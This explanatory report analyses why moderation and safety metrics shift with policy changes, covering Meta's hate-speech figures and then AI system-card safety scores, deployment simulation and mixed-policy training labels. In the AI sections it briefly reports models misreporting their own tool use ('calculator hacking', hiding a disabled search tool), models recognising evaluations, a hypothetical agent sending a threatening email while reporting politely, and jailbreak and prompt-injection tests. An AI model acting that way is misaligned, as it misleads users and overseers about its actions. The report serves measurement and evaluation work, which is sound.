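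$c$ depends on two parts of enforcement, automated detection and user reports. In 2021, automated systems found more than 97% of the hate speech Meta removed (Facebook, 2021). If the share was similar in late 2024, losing every user report would have cut the count by about 3%, so fewer reports alone could not have caused most of the fall. But reports mattered much more once Meta scaled back its systems. Andre Oboler, who heads the Australian Online Hate Prevention Institute, told the Royal Commission that Jewish users were tired of reporting posts and seeing nothing happen.

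Good defended the changes as a way to avoid removing legitimate posts, including posts by Jewish users speaking out against antisemitism. Fewer mistakes can explain only part of the drop. If two in 10 of the 5.8 million actions were mistakes, eliminating them all would have lowered the count by about 1.2 million, but it fell by 4.6 million. However, Meta's estimate covered its removals in general, and the error rate for hate speech may have been higher.

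In the first quarter of 2025, Meta acted on 3.4 million hateful items on Facebook, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. The new rules were in force for all but the first few days of that quarter, yet the count fell by almost another two thirds after the quarter ended. A single change to the rules would normally have most of its effect soon after reviewers adopt it. The later fall fits a gradual withdrawal of automated detection better, although reviewers may also have been slow to apply the new rules.

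Meta could separate the causes with data that it probably holds in some form:

- **Narrower rules:** Experts could label a random sample of the items removed in late 2024 under both versions of the policy. The share that only the old version forbids shows how much of the old count the rewrite eliminated.
- **Less detection:** Engineers could run the old systems, at their old thresholds, on posts from 2025 without removing anything. Reviewers would then count how many of the flagged posts break the new rules and stayed up.
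- **Fewer reports:** Meta could publish the number of hate reports it received each quarter and the share it upheld. If the number held steady while the upheld share fell, the cause would be the rules or the reviewers.
- **Less hateful content:** Labellers could apply one version of the policy to random samples of everything people posted in both quarters, including posts that Meta later removed.

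The last sample has to include removed posts, because otherwise a platform that removes less will seem to have more hate speech even if people post the same amount of it.

### Why prevalence stayed flat

Good preferred to talk about prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content, which he said had remained low. Statista's *Prevalence of hate speech violations on Facebook worldwide* reports that hate-speech prevalence on Facebook was 0.02% in the third quarter of 2023 and had been steady since early 2022. Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026) reports that Good put hateful conduct at roughly 0.02% of content in July 2026. Meta's reports for the quarters in between do not list hateful conduct among the categories whose prevalence changed.

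The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* argues that a 79% fall in removals with almost no effect on prevalence "should not be possible". The institute reasons that either Meta used to remove huge amounts of hate speech that nobody would have seen, or the metric fails to capture what people see.

The institute's own figures suggest a less dramatic answer. It estimates that 100,000 Australian Facebook users see 577,430 views of hateful material a year, or nearly six views each. At that rate, 3 billion users would account for about 17 billion views a year, or 4.3 billion a quarter. (The institute gives a worldwide total of 5.8 billion a year, which is only a third of what its rate implies.)

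If the 4.6 million items Meta no longer acts on each quarter all stayed up and drew 100 views each, they would add 460 million views and raise prevalence from 0.020% to about 0.022%, which still rounds to 0.02%. Prevalence would reach 0.03% if each item drew about 470 views. Many comments never reach that many people, so removals could fall sharply while prevalence barely changed.

The institute's second possibility remains open because the rule behind the metric changed. Prevalence was 0.02% in both 2023 and 2026, but the first figure counts views of content that the old rules banned, and the second counts only views of content that the new rules ban. Suppose a quarter of the hateful views before January 2025 were of posts that the new rules allow. Prevalence under the new rules would then have been 0.015% before the change, so it would have risen by a third to reach 0.02%. Rounding adds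 uncertainty, since a reported 0.02% could be anything from 0.015% to 0.025%.

If the rewrite had only removed prohibitions, a truly flat rate would mean that views of hateful content, counted under either version of the policy, had stayed level or risen. It would not show whether people posted less hate, because they could have done so while Meta left more of it up.

Oboler would rather report views of violating posts as a yearly rate per 100,000 people, the format used for crime statistics. This makes the scale easier to grasp, but it doesn't make rates from before and after a rule change comparable, because posts exempted by the new rule drop out of his figure too.

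Meta's measurements for other categories show that prevalence figures can change for many reasons. Its figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026, and Meta gave a different reason for almost every change.

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and work to reduce mistaken removals |
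| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Mainly new training and procedures for reviewers, after a rise in April to June from efforts to avoid mistakes |
| Oct–Dec 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection systems |
| Apr–Jun 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Meta attributed the jump in the third quarter of 2025 largely to how labellers classified content, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). It had reported a similar increase a year earlier, in *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024), and stressed that the platform did not contain more violating content. Comparing late 2024 with mid-2026 therefore greatly exaggerates any growth in violent posts, but the published ranges don't show by how much.

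The same difficulty may soon affect figures for hateful conduct. In March 2026, Meta announced that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), which covers the first half of that year, attributes a fall in adult nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If similar tools also labelled the samples used to measure prevalence, some of that fall could be due to the change in measurement.

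### Two outside measurements

Researchers outside Meta can choose a definition of hate and keep it fixed even when Meta changes its policy. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, did this in a June 2026 report. It collected nearly 8 million comments on the Facebook posts of 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and the six months after Meta's changes.

According to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*, researchers used an AI system to find comments likely to break Meta's current policies. They applied the same rules to comments from before and after the rule change, so a change in what counts as a violation cannot explain the difference between the two periods.

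| Category | Six months before | Six months after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 |
| Hateful conduct | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 |

These are counts, so they also depend on how many comments people wrote. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* reported that the researchers pointed to greater exposure to political content as well as to the looser policies. But for growth in comments to explain the whole rise, with the rate of hateful comments staying level, the number of comments would have to have grown more than fourfold, with about 1.5 million of the 8 million written before the changes and 6.5 million after.

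A more serious weakness is that researchers can only collect comments that are still online. Meta's systems were removing more hate in 2024, and the comments they deleted could not appear in the data. The increase therefore reflects both what people wrote and what Meta left up. This distinction may not matter to a member of Congress reading the comments, but it means the study cannot show that Facebook users became four times as hateful.

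The sample also covers an unusual year in politics, with a presidential election before the changes and a new administration after them. Comments aimed at prominent politicians are weak evidence about hate elsewhere on Facebook. The AI system judged each comment, so if its errors vary by subject, a change in what people debate could distort the comparison.

Meta replied that the prevalence of hateful conduct "did not increase throughout 2025". It told the news agency AFP that it could not address the report's claims because it had not received the report before publication, according to eNCA's *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation* (2026). The reply doesn't contradict CCDH's result. Meta's measure covers views across the whole platform, where 30,000 comments would be too few to change the rounded figure. Meta's measure also switched from the old rules to the new ones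 in January 2025, while CCDH used the new rules throughout.

In January and February 2026, researchers at the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, reported 150 accounts and 103 posts to Instagram through the ordinary reporting form. Instagram removed 7% of these 253 items, or about 18, according to Israel National News. The ADL published the result in April and blamed Meta's "moderation rollback".

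The test can't support that conclusion by itself, because there is no matching figure from before January 2025. The definition of a violation stayed the same within the two months, but the ADL's researchers chose the items and decided which broke the rules. Some items also fell outside the hateful-conduct policy. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* mentions at least 23 accounts that spread propaganda for Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Meta never relaxed its ban on terrorist groups and still uses proactive detection to enforce it, so leaving those accounts up would be an enforcement failure regardless of the changes to the hate-speech rules.

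At the Royal Commission in July, Good rejected the broader charge that the 2025 changes had led to more antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. He said that Meta was closely monitoring how much content it missed because nobody reported it, and that user reporting tends to work well. Commissioner Virginia Bell responded by citing four antisemitic posts connected to the inquiry, which Meta's reviewers had first found acceptable and removed only after a second review.

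Removal rates like the ADL's depend heavily on what people report and how. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism and can send reports directly to Meta's safety teams, told the Royal Commission that Meta had removed 57.3% of all the antisemitic content CyberWell had reported, and 76.6% of the reported content that clearly broke Meta's policy. If Meta narrowed its policy to allow more antisemitic content, the first rate would fall even if Meta enforced its rules just as well. The second rate would be less affected, because the newly allowed content would no longer be counted.

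### When rules widen

A broader rule should increase removals, but better detection can increase them too. Facebook's removals of hate speech roughly doubled between the first and second quarters of 2020, and Instagram's rose from about 808,000 posts to 3.3 million. Facebook had published revisions of its hate-speech policy on 26 March and 22 June, near the start and end of the second quarter. But Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice-president of integrity, attributed the rise largely to better automated detection, according to AdExchanger's *The amount of hate speech Facebook found on its platform doubled*.

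Facebook's October 2020 ban on Holocaust denial is a clearer example of a widened rule, and it shows why the effect on removals may be slow to appear. A month before the ban, a user posted Holocaust denial on Instagram. The ban made the post a violation, but it stayed online for about three and a half years, even though users reported it six times and two human reviewers examined it. Good agreed that Meta should have removed it when the ban took effect.

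An old post that breaks a newly widened rule is counted in the quarter when Meta removes it, not the quarter when its author wrote it or the rule changed. If a company searches its archive as soon as it widens a rule, years of old posts can enter the count at once and look like a sudden rise in hate speech. If it waits for reports, the same posts enter the count gradually over years.

Reported prevalence, by contrast, fell after the ban. Kantor had estimated it from a sample of views labelled by reviewers in different languages and regions, and a year later Facebook announced that it had dropped by almost half. If the other edits that year also only added prohibitions, then views of hateful content decreased whether judged by the old rules or the new ones. However, Facebook published several further revisions over those 12 months, and even one substantial exemption among them would weaken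 this conclusion.

### When the reporting categories change

Regulators can also change which cases a published rate includes. In April 2026, the European Commission published its first results from monitoring how platforms respond to reports of illegal hate speech under a revised voluntary code of conduct. INACH, a network of groups that monitor online hate, published considerably different results from the same exercise. INACH's *Q2 Digest Bulletin 2026* (2026) explains that the Commission left out cases that the platforms said were disputed or contained errors.

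If organisations report 100 posts, and a platform removes 50, disputes 30 and leaves up 20 that it accepts are illegal, the removal rate is 50% with the disputed cases and 71% without them. Disputed cases are often near the edge of a rule, where edits to the rule have the most effect. Excluding them makes the removal rate less sensitive to edits, but it lets platforms influence their own rate by choosing which cases to dispute.

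A category can also keep its name while its contents change. Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025) for Facebook, required by the EU's Digital Services Act, sorts government orders to act against illegal content into categories that include "Hateful Conduct", with 391 orders, and "Bullying and Harassment", with 29. These names resemble those of Meta's own policies, but the orders are based on the laws of EU member states. Comparing the 391 orders with Meta's global removals for hateful conduct would therefore mix two definitions of the category.

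In 2026, Meta began publishing its enforcement reports every six months instead of every quarter, partly to match EU requirements. It still gives a figure for each quarter, so the quarterly series did not have to change.

At the Royal Commission, lawyers pointed out that the livestreaming platform Kick had narrowed its search for antisemitism-related reports between periods, first dropping the words "or symbols" and later "hate speech". Kick's general counsel, Tiat Oon Ooi, agreed that this was how it appeared but was unsure whether it had made a difference. Kick had also just cut its count for 2025 from 783 reports to 88, after finding that the original search had captured irrelevant emails. Even the corrected totals could not show a trend, because the narrower search terms had changed the definition of what was counted.

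### Which measures a policy edit affects most

The number of items actioned is the common measure most sensitive to a rule change. A policy edit changes which items count as violations, and a broader rule can also add old posts to the total. Because many other factors also affect the total, nobody can use it to work out the effect of the edit.

Prevalence depends just as much on the wording of the rule, but relabelling one sample of views under both versions is enough to correct for an edit. That correction is harder for particular kinds of hate in Meta's data. The data does not record which group a hateful post targets, and none of the major platforms could tell the Royal Commission from its own data whether antisemitism was rising or falling, according to The Australian Jewish News' *Platforms can't measure antisemitism*. A stable label for the target would let analysts track antisemitic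 posts even when the rules on them changed.

A rule change also directly affects enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. Meta put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025. When a policy begins to allow posts it used to prohibit, removing them becomes a mistake, so precision can fall even if the enforcement systems haven't changed. It can then recover as engineers adapt the systems to the new rules. A company that removes less will naturally make fewer mistakes, as Social Media Today pointed out, but precision improves only if mistakes fall by a larger percentage than removals.

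Exempting posts from a rule affects the proactive rate less, because it removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. The rate changes only if automated systems found the exempted posts more or less easily than the rest. For Meta in 2025, changes in detection probably had a much larger effect than exemptions.

People can report whatever offends them, so the number of user reports hardly depends on the written policy and is a poor measure of violations. Kick received 179,914 reports of hate, doxxing (publishing someone's private details) or terrorism in the first five months of 2026 and acted on fewer than 1%. Ooi attributed the low rate to false alarms, but Kick had not removed those from its totals, so the rate could also reflect weak enforcement.

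An outside count with a fixed definition, such as CCDH's, is the least affected by policy changes. Its main weakness is that researchers see only the posts the platform has left online. Meta could fix this by storing a random sample of posts before its systems act on them and letting independent researchers label the sample under a fixed definition.

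## Safety scores in AI system cards from one release to the next

When AI developers release a major new model, they usually publish a system card, which reports how they tested the model and what they found. The violations in a card come from the model's answers to prompts that the developer chose, so a developer such as OpenAI can also give an old model this year's test. A social platform such as Meta can relabel last year's posts, but it can't recreate the conditions in which people posted them. Developers often retest old models and print the old and new scores side by side, so comparisons within one card are fairly sound. Comparisons between cards are much weaker because the tests keep changing.

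### When a test becomes too easy

By 2025, OpenAI's models scored almost perfectly on its standard test of disallowed content. In the system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI called the test "relatively saturated" and said it was no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety. OpenAI now relies on the harder Production Benchmarks, which it built around conversations that its models handled badly. Scores on the old set can't be converted into scores on the new one because the prompts are different.

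A developer can also make an old test harder by removing the easy prompts. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI did this to StrongReject, an academic test of jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training. It dropped the examples on which all its models, including the older GPT-4o, had consistently been safe. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts, including 900 that every model has always passed. An old model that fails 20 prompts and a new one that fails 10 score 98% and 99% on the full test, but 80% and 90% once those 900 are removed. Each model fails the same number of prompts on both tests, so a reader who knows how many prompts the developer removed can convert the scores exactly. But the shorter test would miss a later model's failures on the removed prompts.

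Retiring a whole test carries the same risk. In the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while it works. OpenAI said recent models had saturated both. Two months earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000 on one and 0.910 on the other.

The replacement prompts can favour the new model. In a test on high-risk biology, GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3% of the jailbreak attempts, compared with 11.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that low scores for the older models are expected, because it had instructed attacker models to write prompts that would jailbreak earlier GPT models. Choosing prompts this way can produce a large gap between equally safe models. If two models each fail independently on a random 10% of all prompts, then on a test made up only of the first model's failures, the first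 scores 0% and the second about 90%.

Half of the biology prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. Those prompts test whether Astra learned a general defence or only the attacks it had seen, but they don't remove the bias against the older models. A comparison between Astra and GPT-6 Sol, which refused 85.8%, is probably fairer, since both are newer than the models the attackers targeted. The Production Benchmarks have a milder form of the same bias.

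OpenAI has also extended its tests to new subjects. It added sets on mental health and emotional reliance in October 2025, and its August 2026 update on GPT-5.6 included the first tests dedicated to users under 18. A new test has no earlier scores for comparison unless the developer runs older models on it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol when it repeated the under-18 tests for Astra.

Those tests also show that two scores with the same category name may not be comparable. OpenAI tests gore, one of the six under-18 categories, with its protections for teenagers switched on and grades the results by its standards for teenagers. It runs the main gore test without system-level safeguards, which are protections outside the model itself. The two gore scores are therefore based on different policies and different systems.

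### Misleading category names

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) announced two changes to the categories in its main test. OpenAI merged "harassment" and "hate" into a single evaluation called "hate" to remove overlaps, and renamed "violence" to "gore" without changing the test. A reader who matches categories by name would wrongly compare the old "hate" with the broader new one and treat "gore" as a new category.

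When a developer merges two categories, readers can't always work out from the old scores what the merged category would have scored. Suppose the hate and harassment tests had 100 prompts each, 30 of them shared, and a model failed 10 prompts in each test, including the same six shared prompts. The merged test has 170 prompts and 14 failures, a failure rate of 8.2%, although the rate was 10% in both of the old categories. Calculating the merged rate requires the result for each prompt, which system cards don't usually include.

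OpenAI kept the scores within the card comparable by reporting results on the new categories for every model it listed. Each score below is the share of answers that did not break the relevant policy.

| Category | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.987 |
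| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.925 | 0.962 |
| Hate | 0.927 | 0.943 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| Self-harm | 0.961 | 0.987 | 0.917 | 0.945 |
| Gore | 0.877 | 0.831 | 0.800 | 0.708 |
| Sexual | 0.940 | 0.933 | 0.944 | 0.948 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.948 | 0.966 | 0.938 | 0.973 |

OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to earlier ones except on gore. The simple average of the eight scores is almost the same for GPT-5.5 (93.1%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (93.0%), but only because a lower gore score offsets an improvement in the average of the other seven, from 95.0% to 96.2%.

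The gore scores also seem to come from a small set of prompts. Every gore score in OpenAI's table, including those for three models not shown here, matches a whole number of passes out of 65. If the test has 65 prompts, GPT-5.5 failed 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed 19. With independent samples, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The evidence of a real decline from GPT-5.5 is stronger for GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest of the three GPT-5.6 models, which scored 0.585, or 27 failures. The extremism test likewise appears to have 53 prompts, so the drop from 1.000 for GPT-5.4 to 0.925 for GPT-5.5 would represent four failed prompts.

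Between July and September 2026, OpenAI also renamed its main metric from "not_unsafe" to "safe completion rate". The first checks that the model's output is not disallowed, while the second checks the model's "response and actions". The two metrics should give the same result for a question in an ordinary chat, but they can differ when the model works as an agent. For example, if an agent sends a threatening email and then politely reports that it has finished the task, its final message could pass the first check even though the email fails the second.

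Test names alone may not show whether a test is new. The September card for GPT-6 Astra lists "Coding Deception" first among its deception tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, lists "Blocker Deception" first, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, uses that name again. Before comparing scores on these tests, a reader would have to find out whether OpenAI renamed the old test, revised it or wrote another.

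### OpenAI's warning about older scores

In both the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, OpenAI warns that readers should generally not compare scores in the current table directly with scores outside it, because policies, graders, datasets and other details of measurement change. The warning covers three of the four reasons a rate can change: the policy version, the labeller and the sample.

The fourth reason, the model's behaviour, can complicate even a repeated test, because OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model and developers can update a model without renaming it. "GPT-5.6 Sol" in a September table may therefore behave differently from "GPT-5.6 Sol" in July, particularly since OpenAI published an update to the GPT-5.6 models in August.

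Safety scores also depend on the settings used in testing. OpenAI said in August that it measures safety at the lowest reasoning setting available in its products, because that setting covers the vast majority of use, but several alignment results in the Astra card come from the highest setting. In one of these tests, OpenAI disabled the search tool and counted how often the model's answer did not disclose this. The rate was 1.6% at maximum reasoning effort, but about 3% when OpenAI gave Astra a simulated time budget of between four minutes and four hours.

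The warning is broad, but some scores in older cards are still useful, such as those from HealthBench, a test of medical answers with a published scoring guide. OpenAI's July and September cards give the same HealthBench scores for GPT-5.5 and the GPT-5.6 models, and even the average answer lengths match to the character. OpenAI evidently carried the old results over instead of running the test again. On the professional version of HealthBench, the two cards together show scores of 46.2 for GPT-5, 51.8 for GPT-5.5, 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra.

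HealthBench mainly measures the quality of medical answers, so a rewrite of OpenAI's content policy doesn't change what counts as a good score. But old results can still contain errors. On 22 September, OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench values because it had misconfigured the test, so any copies of the earlier values are wrong.

That day OpenAI also reported a small change to five of its alignment tests and published new scores for Astra alongside those for two smaller models. If Astra and its settings stayed the same, the difference between its old and new scores shows the effect of the change.

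### Anthropic's new drugs category

In April 2026, Anthropic reported harmless response rates of 97.84% for Claude Mythos Preview and 99.27% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model therefore gave harmful answers about three times as often (2.16% compared with 0.73%). Almost all of the gap came from a drug category that Anthropic had newly added to the test.

Both models took the same test, so the gap is a real difference in behaviour under Anthropic's current definition of harm. But with only the earlier categories, the two models would have looked almost equally safe. The average also understates how much the models differ on drugs. If it weighted 16 categories equally (the number Anthropic later used for Claude Fable 5.1), a 1.43-point gap caused by one category would mean a difference of about 23 points within that category.

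The score in Opus 4.6's own card is not a fair baseline for Mythos Preview, because the test didn't yet include the drugs category.

How serious the gap is depends on the policy. If Anthropic graded drug answers as conservatively in April as it later did for Fable 5.1, some of the Mythos Preview answers it marked as failures may have been harm-reduction advice.

Anthropic has also made the grading stricter in its test on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The test now counts partial help as harmful. Suppose a model fully assists with two of 100 requests, partly assists with 10 and refuses the rest. Its harmless response rate is 98% if only full help counts as harmful and 88% if partial help does too. A developer could keep scores comparable by publishing all three counts, because readers could then calculate the rate under either rule.

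### Reading a restated score

A restatement is an old result that has been recomputed with the current policy, test set or grader and published again. Anthropic has reported Claude Opus 4's harmless response rate in the system cards for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and Mythos 5's rate in the cards for Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1.

If a model's restated score differs from its first one, the test may have changed, or the model may have. Let $S(m,k)$ be the score of model $m$ on the test in card $k$. If the developer updates model $A$ to $A'$ between the first card and the second, then

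$$S(A',2) - S(A,1) = \underbrace{[S(A',2) - S(A,2)]}_{\text{model update}} + \underbrace{[S(A,2) - S(A,1)]}_{\text{test update}}$$

The difference between the two published scores combines the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the test. To separate these effects, the developer also needs $S(A,2)$, the score of the original model on the new test.

A model update could plausibly explain a change in a model's score between two cards if the developer tests the version currently in service, as OpenAI does, and has updated it since the first card. This explanation is more likely if the score moved mainly in an area the developer had announced it was improving. If the developer tested an identical copy of the model under the same settings, the difference must come from chance or a change in the test.

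Safety scores can vary by chance because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For a model that passes 80% of 65 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way if each answer is independent. Developers can avoid this noise by storing the original answers and grading them again, since any change in the score must then come from the policy or the grader.

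Above all, readers need a precise description of the old model. In the card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic compared the false positives from the model's cybersecurity filters with those that Fable 5 produced "at launch", so later updates to Fable 5 cannot explain any difference between the two.

Restating older models' scores makes the scores in one card comparable, but it doesn't automatically create a long series. Each card covers only the older models the developer chose to retest, and the next card may use different prompts and rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 table is unusually helpful because it includes four earlier generations, back to GPT-5.1. To extend such a table, the developer has to keep old models usable and pay to run them every time the test changes.

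Restating scores also makes it harder to judge whether a company kept its promises. Suppose a company promised that a model would score at least 98%, and the model scored 98.4% on the test in use at the time. A restated score of 97.3% on a harder test doesn't show that the company broke its promise. If the model had fallen short at release, a restated score of 99% on an easier test wouldn't excuse that. The original score and the test that produced it therefore have to stay available.

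### Google's differences without levels

Google's model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro gives safety results as differences from an earlier model. It includes a notice that the results are not directly comparable with those in previous cards, because Google has improved its evaluations.

A difference can be more reliable than a level, because some grader errors cancel out. For a grader with catch rate $r$ and false alarm rate $f$, the measured rates for two models with true rates $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ differ by

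$$(r-f)(\theta_2-\theta_1)$$

If a grader has a catch rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 10%, a true fall of two percentage points appears as a fall of 1.6 points. This holds only if the grader makes errors at the same rates for both models, which is less likely if their answers differ in style or length.

Readers can't judge how safe either model is from the difference between their scores alone. A fall of half a percentage point could take the violation rate from 20% to 19.5%, or from 0.6% to 0.1%. The first change removes one in 40 violations, while the second removes five in six.

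Adding up differences from several cards doesn't give a valid long-term trend either, because the developer in this invented example changes the test with every release.

| Card | Older model's violation rate | Newer model's violation rate | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Model A: 4% | Model B: 3% | −1 point |
| Third, with harder prompts | Model B: 10% | Model C: 8% | −2 points |
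| Fourth, with a narrower policy | Model C: 2% | Model D: 3% | +1 point |

No single test shows that Model D is safer than Model A, even though the differences add up to −2 points. Model A might have scored 1% under the narrower policy, which would make it the safer of the two. The developer would have to run both models on the same test to find out.

### When models recognize the test

Comparing two models on the same test can still mislead if one of them is better at recognizing tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, raised this concern about OpenAI's November card. OpenAI found that the two GPT-6.2 models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges to grow, so he reads similar scores as a sign that alignment is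 falling behind.

The scores alone can't show whether he is right. A model that notices a test might behave better because of it, or might behave the same way everywhere. A developer can measure behaviour in conversations that don't look like tests.

### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI's method for this is called deployment simulation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a procedure that starts from real conversations with an older model:

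1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Label the new answers with graders whose instructions stay fixed.
4. Use the share of violating answers as a forecast of the violation rate after release.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

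The last step works only if the policy version and grader are the same before and after release.

Williams and colleagues tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four GPT-5 models, dated August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about the use of tools. They fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but the predictions for the other models were retrospective.

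The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much better than the difficult-prompt tests in system cards. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases, while the system-card tests were right in seven, about as often as guessing would be. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the result suggests that even in the most carefully restated tables, fully comparable scores can be a poor guide to whether violations will become more common in everyday use.

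The forecasts of exact rates were less precise. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error is a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model did about as well on average across the 20 categories, but the simulation was more useful where rates changed a lot.

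Two further comparisons show where the errors came from.

| Comparison for GPT-5.4 | What the gap measures |
|---|---|
| Simulated answers in GPT-5.2 conversations and in GPT-5.4 conversations | A change in what people ask |
| Simulated and real answers in GPT-5.4 conversations | Flaws in the simulation |

Flaws in the simulation caused most of the largest errors. Without those flaws, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging for comparisons between releases, because engineers can improve a simulation but can't control what users will ask next.

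GPT-5.2 also rarely identified the simulation as a test. When OpenAI asked it to tell evaluations from real use, it classed 5.1% of simulated conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and almost 100% of traditional tests.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5

For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol write new final answers in people's conversations with GPT-5.5. It also ran the same simulation with GPT-5.5 and compared the two, so that flaws common to both would largely cancel out. On average, OpenAI expected about as many violations from the new model as from the old one.

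Two categories showed statistically significant changes. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, and disallowed answers on mental health fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient threshold, a 10% chance of a false alarm for each category, and didn't adjust for testing several categories at once. The GPT-5.4 study had nine disallowed-content categories, and with that many, up to about one significant change would be expected by chance alone.

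The forecast for sexual content is worse for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5, but GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly better in the main test in the same card, at 0.948 against 0.944. Both results can be right because the main test uses difficult prompts and the simulation uses typical ones, and a model can improve on difficult prompts while making more mistakes on typical ones.

The card also forecasts that about 8.6 in every 100,000 answers will violate OpenAI's harassment policy. OpenAI had just merged harassment into hate in its main test, so no score from that test corresponds directly to the forecast.

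OpenAI had published an earlier, experimental forecast in the GPT-5.5 card, and by July 2026 it had real GPT-5.5 conversations to check the forecast against. It decided a fair check was not feasible because it had changed its simulation pipeline so much that the real rates were no longer comparable with the forecast.

OpenAI had the conversations, since it used them to simulate GPT-5.6 Sol, but it lacked a common way to measure the real and simulated answers. The remedy depends on which part of the pipeline had changed, which OpenAI didn't specify. If the graders had changed, OpenAI could have applied the old graders to the real GPT-5.5 answers, or the new graders to stored copies of the simulated ones. If the rules for selecting conversations had changed, it would have had to draw the real sample again under the old rules. A better simulator would not have prevented the check, because the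 check was partly meant to measure the old simulator's flaws.

OpenAI promised to prioritize such checks in future cards. Two months later, the GPT-6 Astra card included no forecast of disallowed content in its model safety section. OpenAI reported a simulation of misaligned behaviour, such as deception or ignoring instructions, in coding work by its own staff.

The appendix on GPT-6 Sol gives results from a simulation of this kind. OpenAI compared GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 50,319 tasks and counted 42 serious flags for the new model and 66 for the old one, a fall of 36%. GPT-6 Sol also showed signs of suspecting a test in 4.76% of tasks, compared with 2.56% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which any of the three simulated models voiced this suspicion, the fall was about 37%. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain the improvement, although a model can suspect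 a test without writing it down.

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, but they can run a rougher version of the simulation on public chats. OpenAI tried this with 100,000 conversations from the public WildChat collection, and the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data.

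## Training data labelled under more than one policy

When a company changes its content policy, its existing safety labels stay in the training data until someone removes or replaces them. Reviewers then label new items under the new version, so similar items end up with opposite labels. A classifier trained on this data usually isn't given the policy version used for each label.

### What a classifier learns from the mixture

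Suppose a platform has 100,000 labelled comments, and 1,200 of them insult a religious group in an argument about public money, like the comment about the church and its schools. Reviewers labelled 900 of these as violating under version 1 and the other 300 as not violating under version 2. The share of these labels that follow the old rule, $a$, is 75%.

Engineers commonly train classifiers to minimize log loss, a penalty that grows as the classifier gives less probability to the label in the data. If the classifier can't tell the 900 comments from the 300, it gives them all about the same probability $p$ of violating. Its average penalty on them is

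$$-a\log p-(1-a)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p=a$. The classifier therefore gives each comment a 75% probability of violating. It is well calibrated, because 75% of the labels on these comments do say "violating", but none of the comments violates the current policy.

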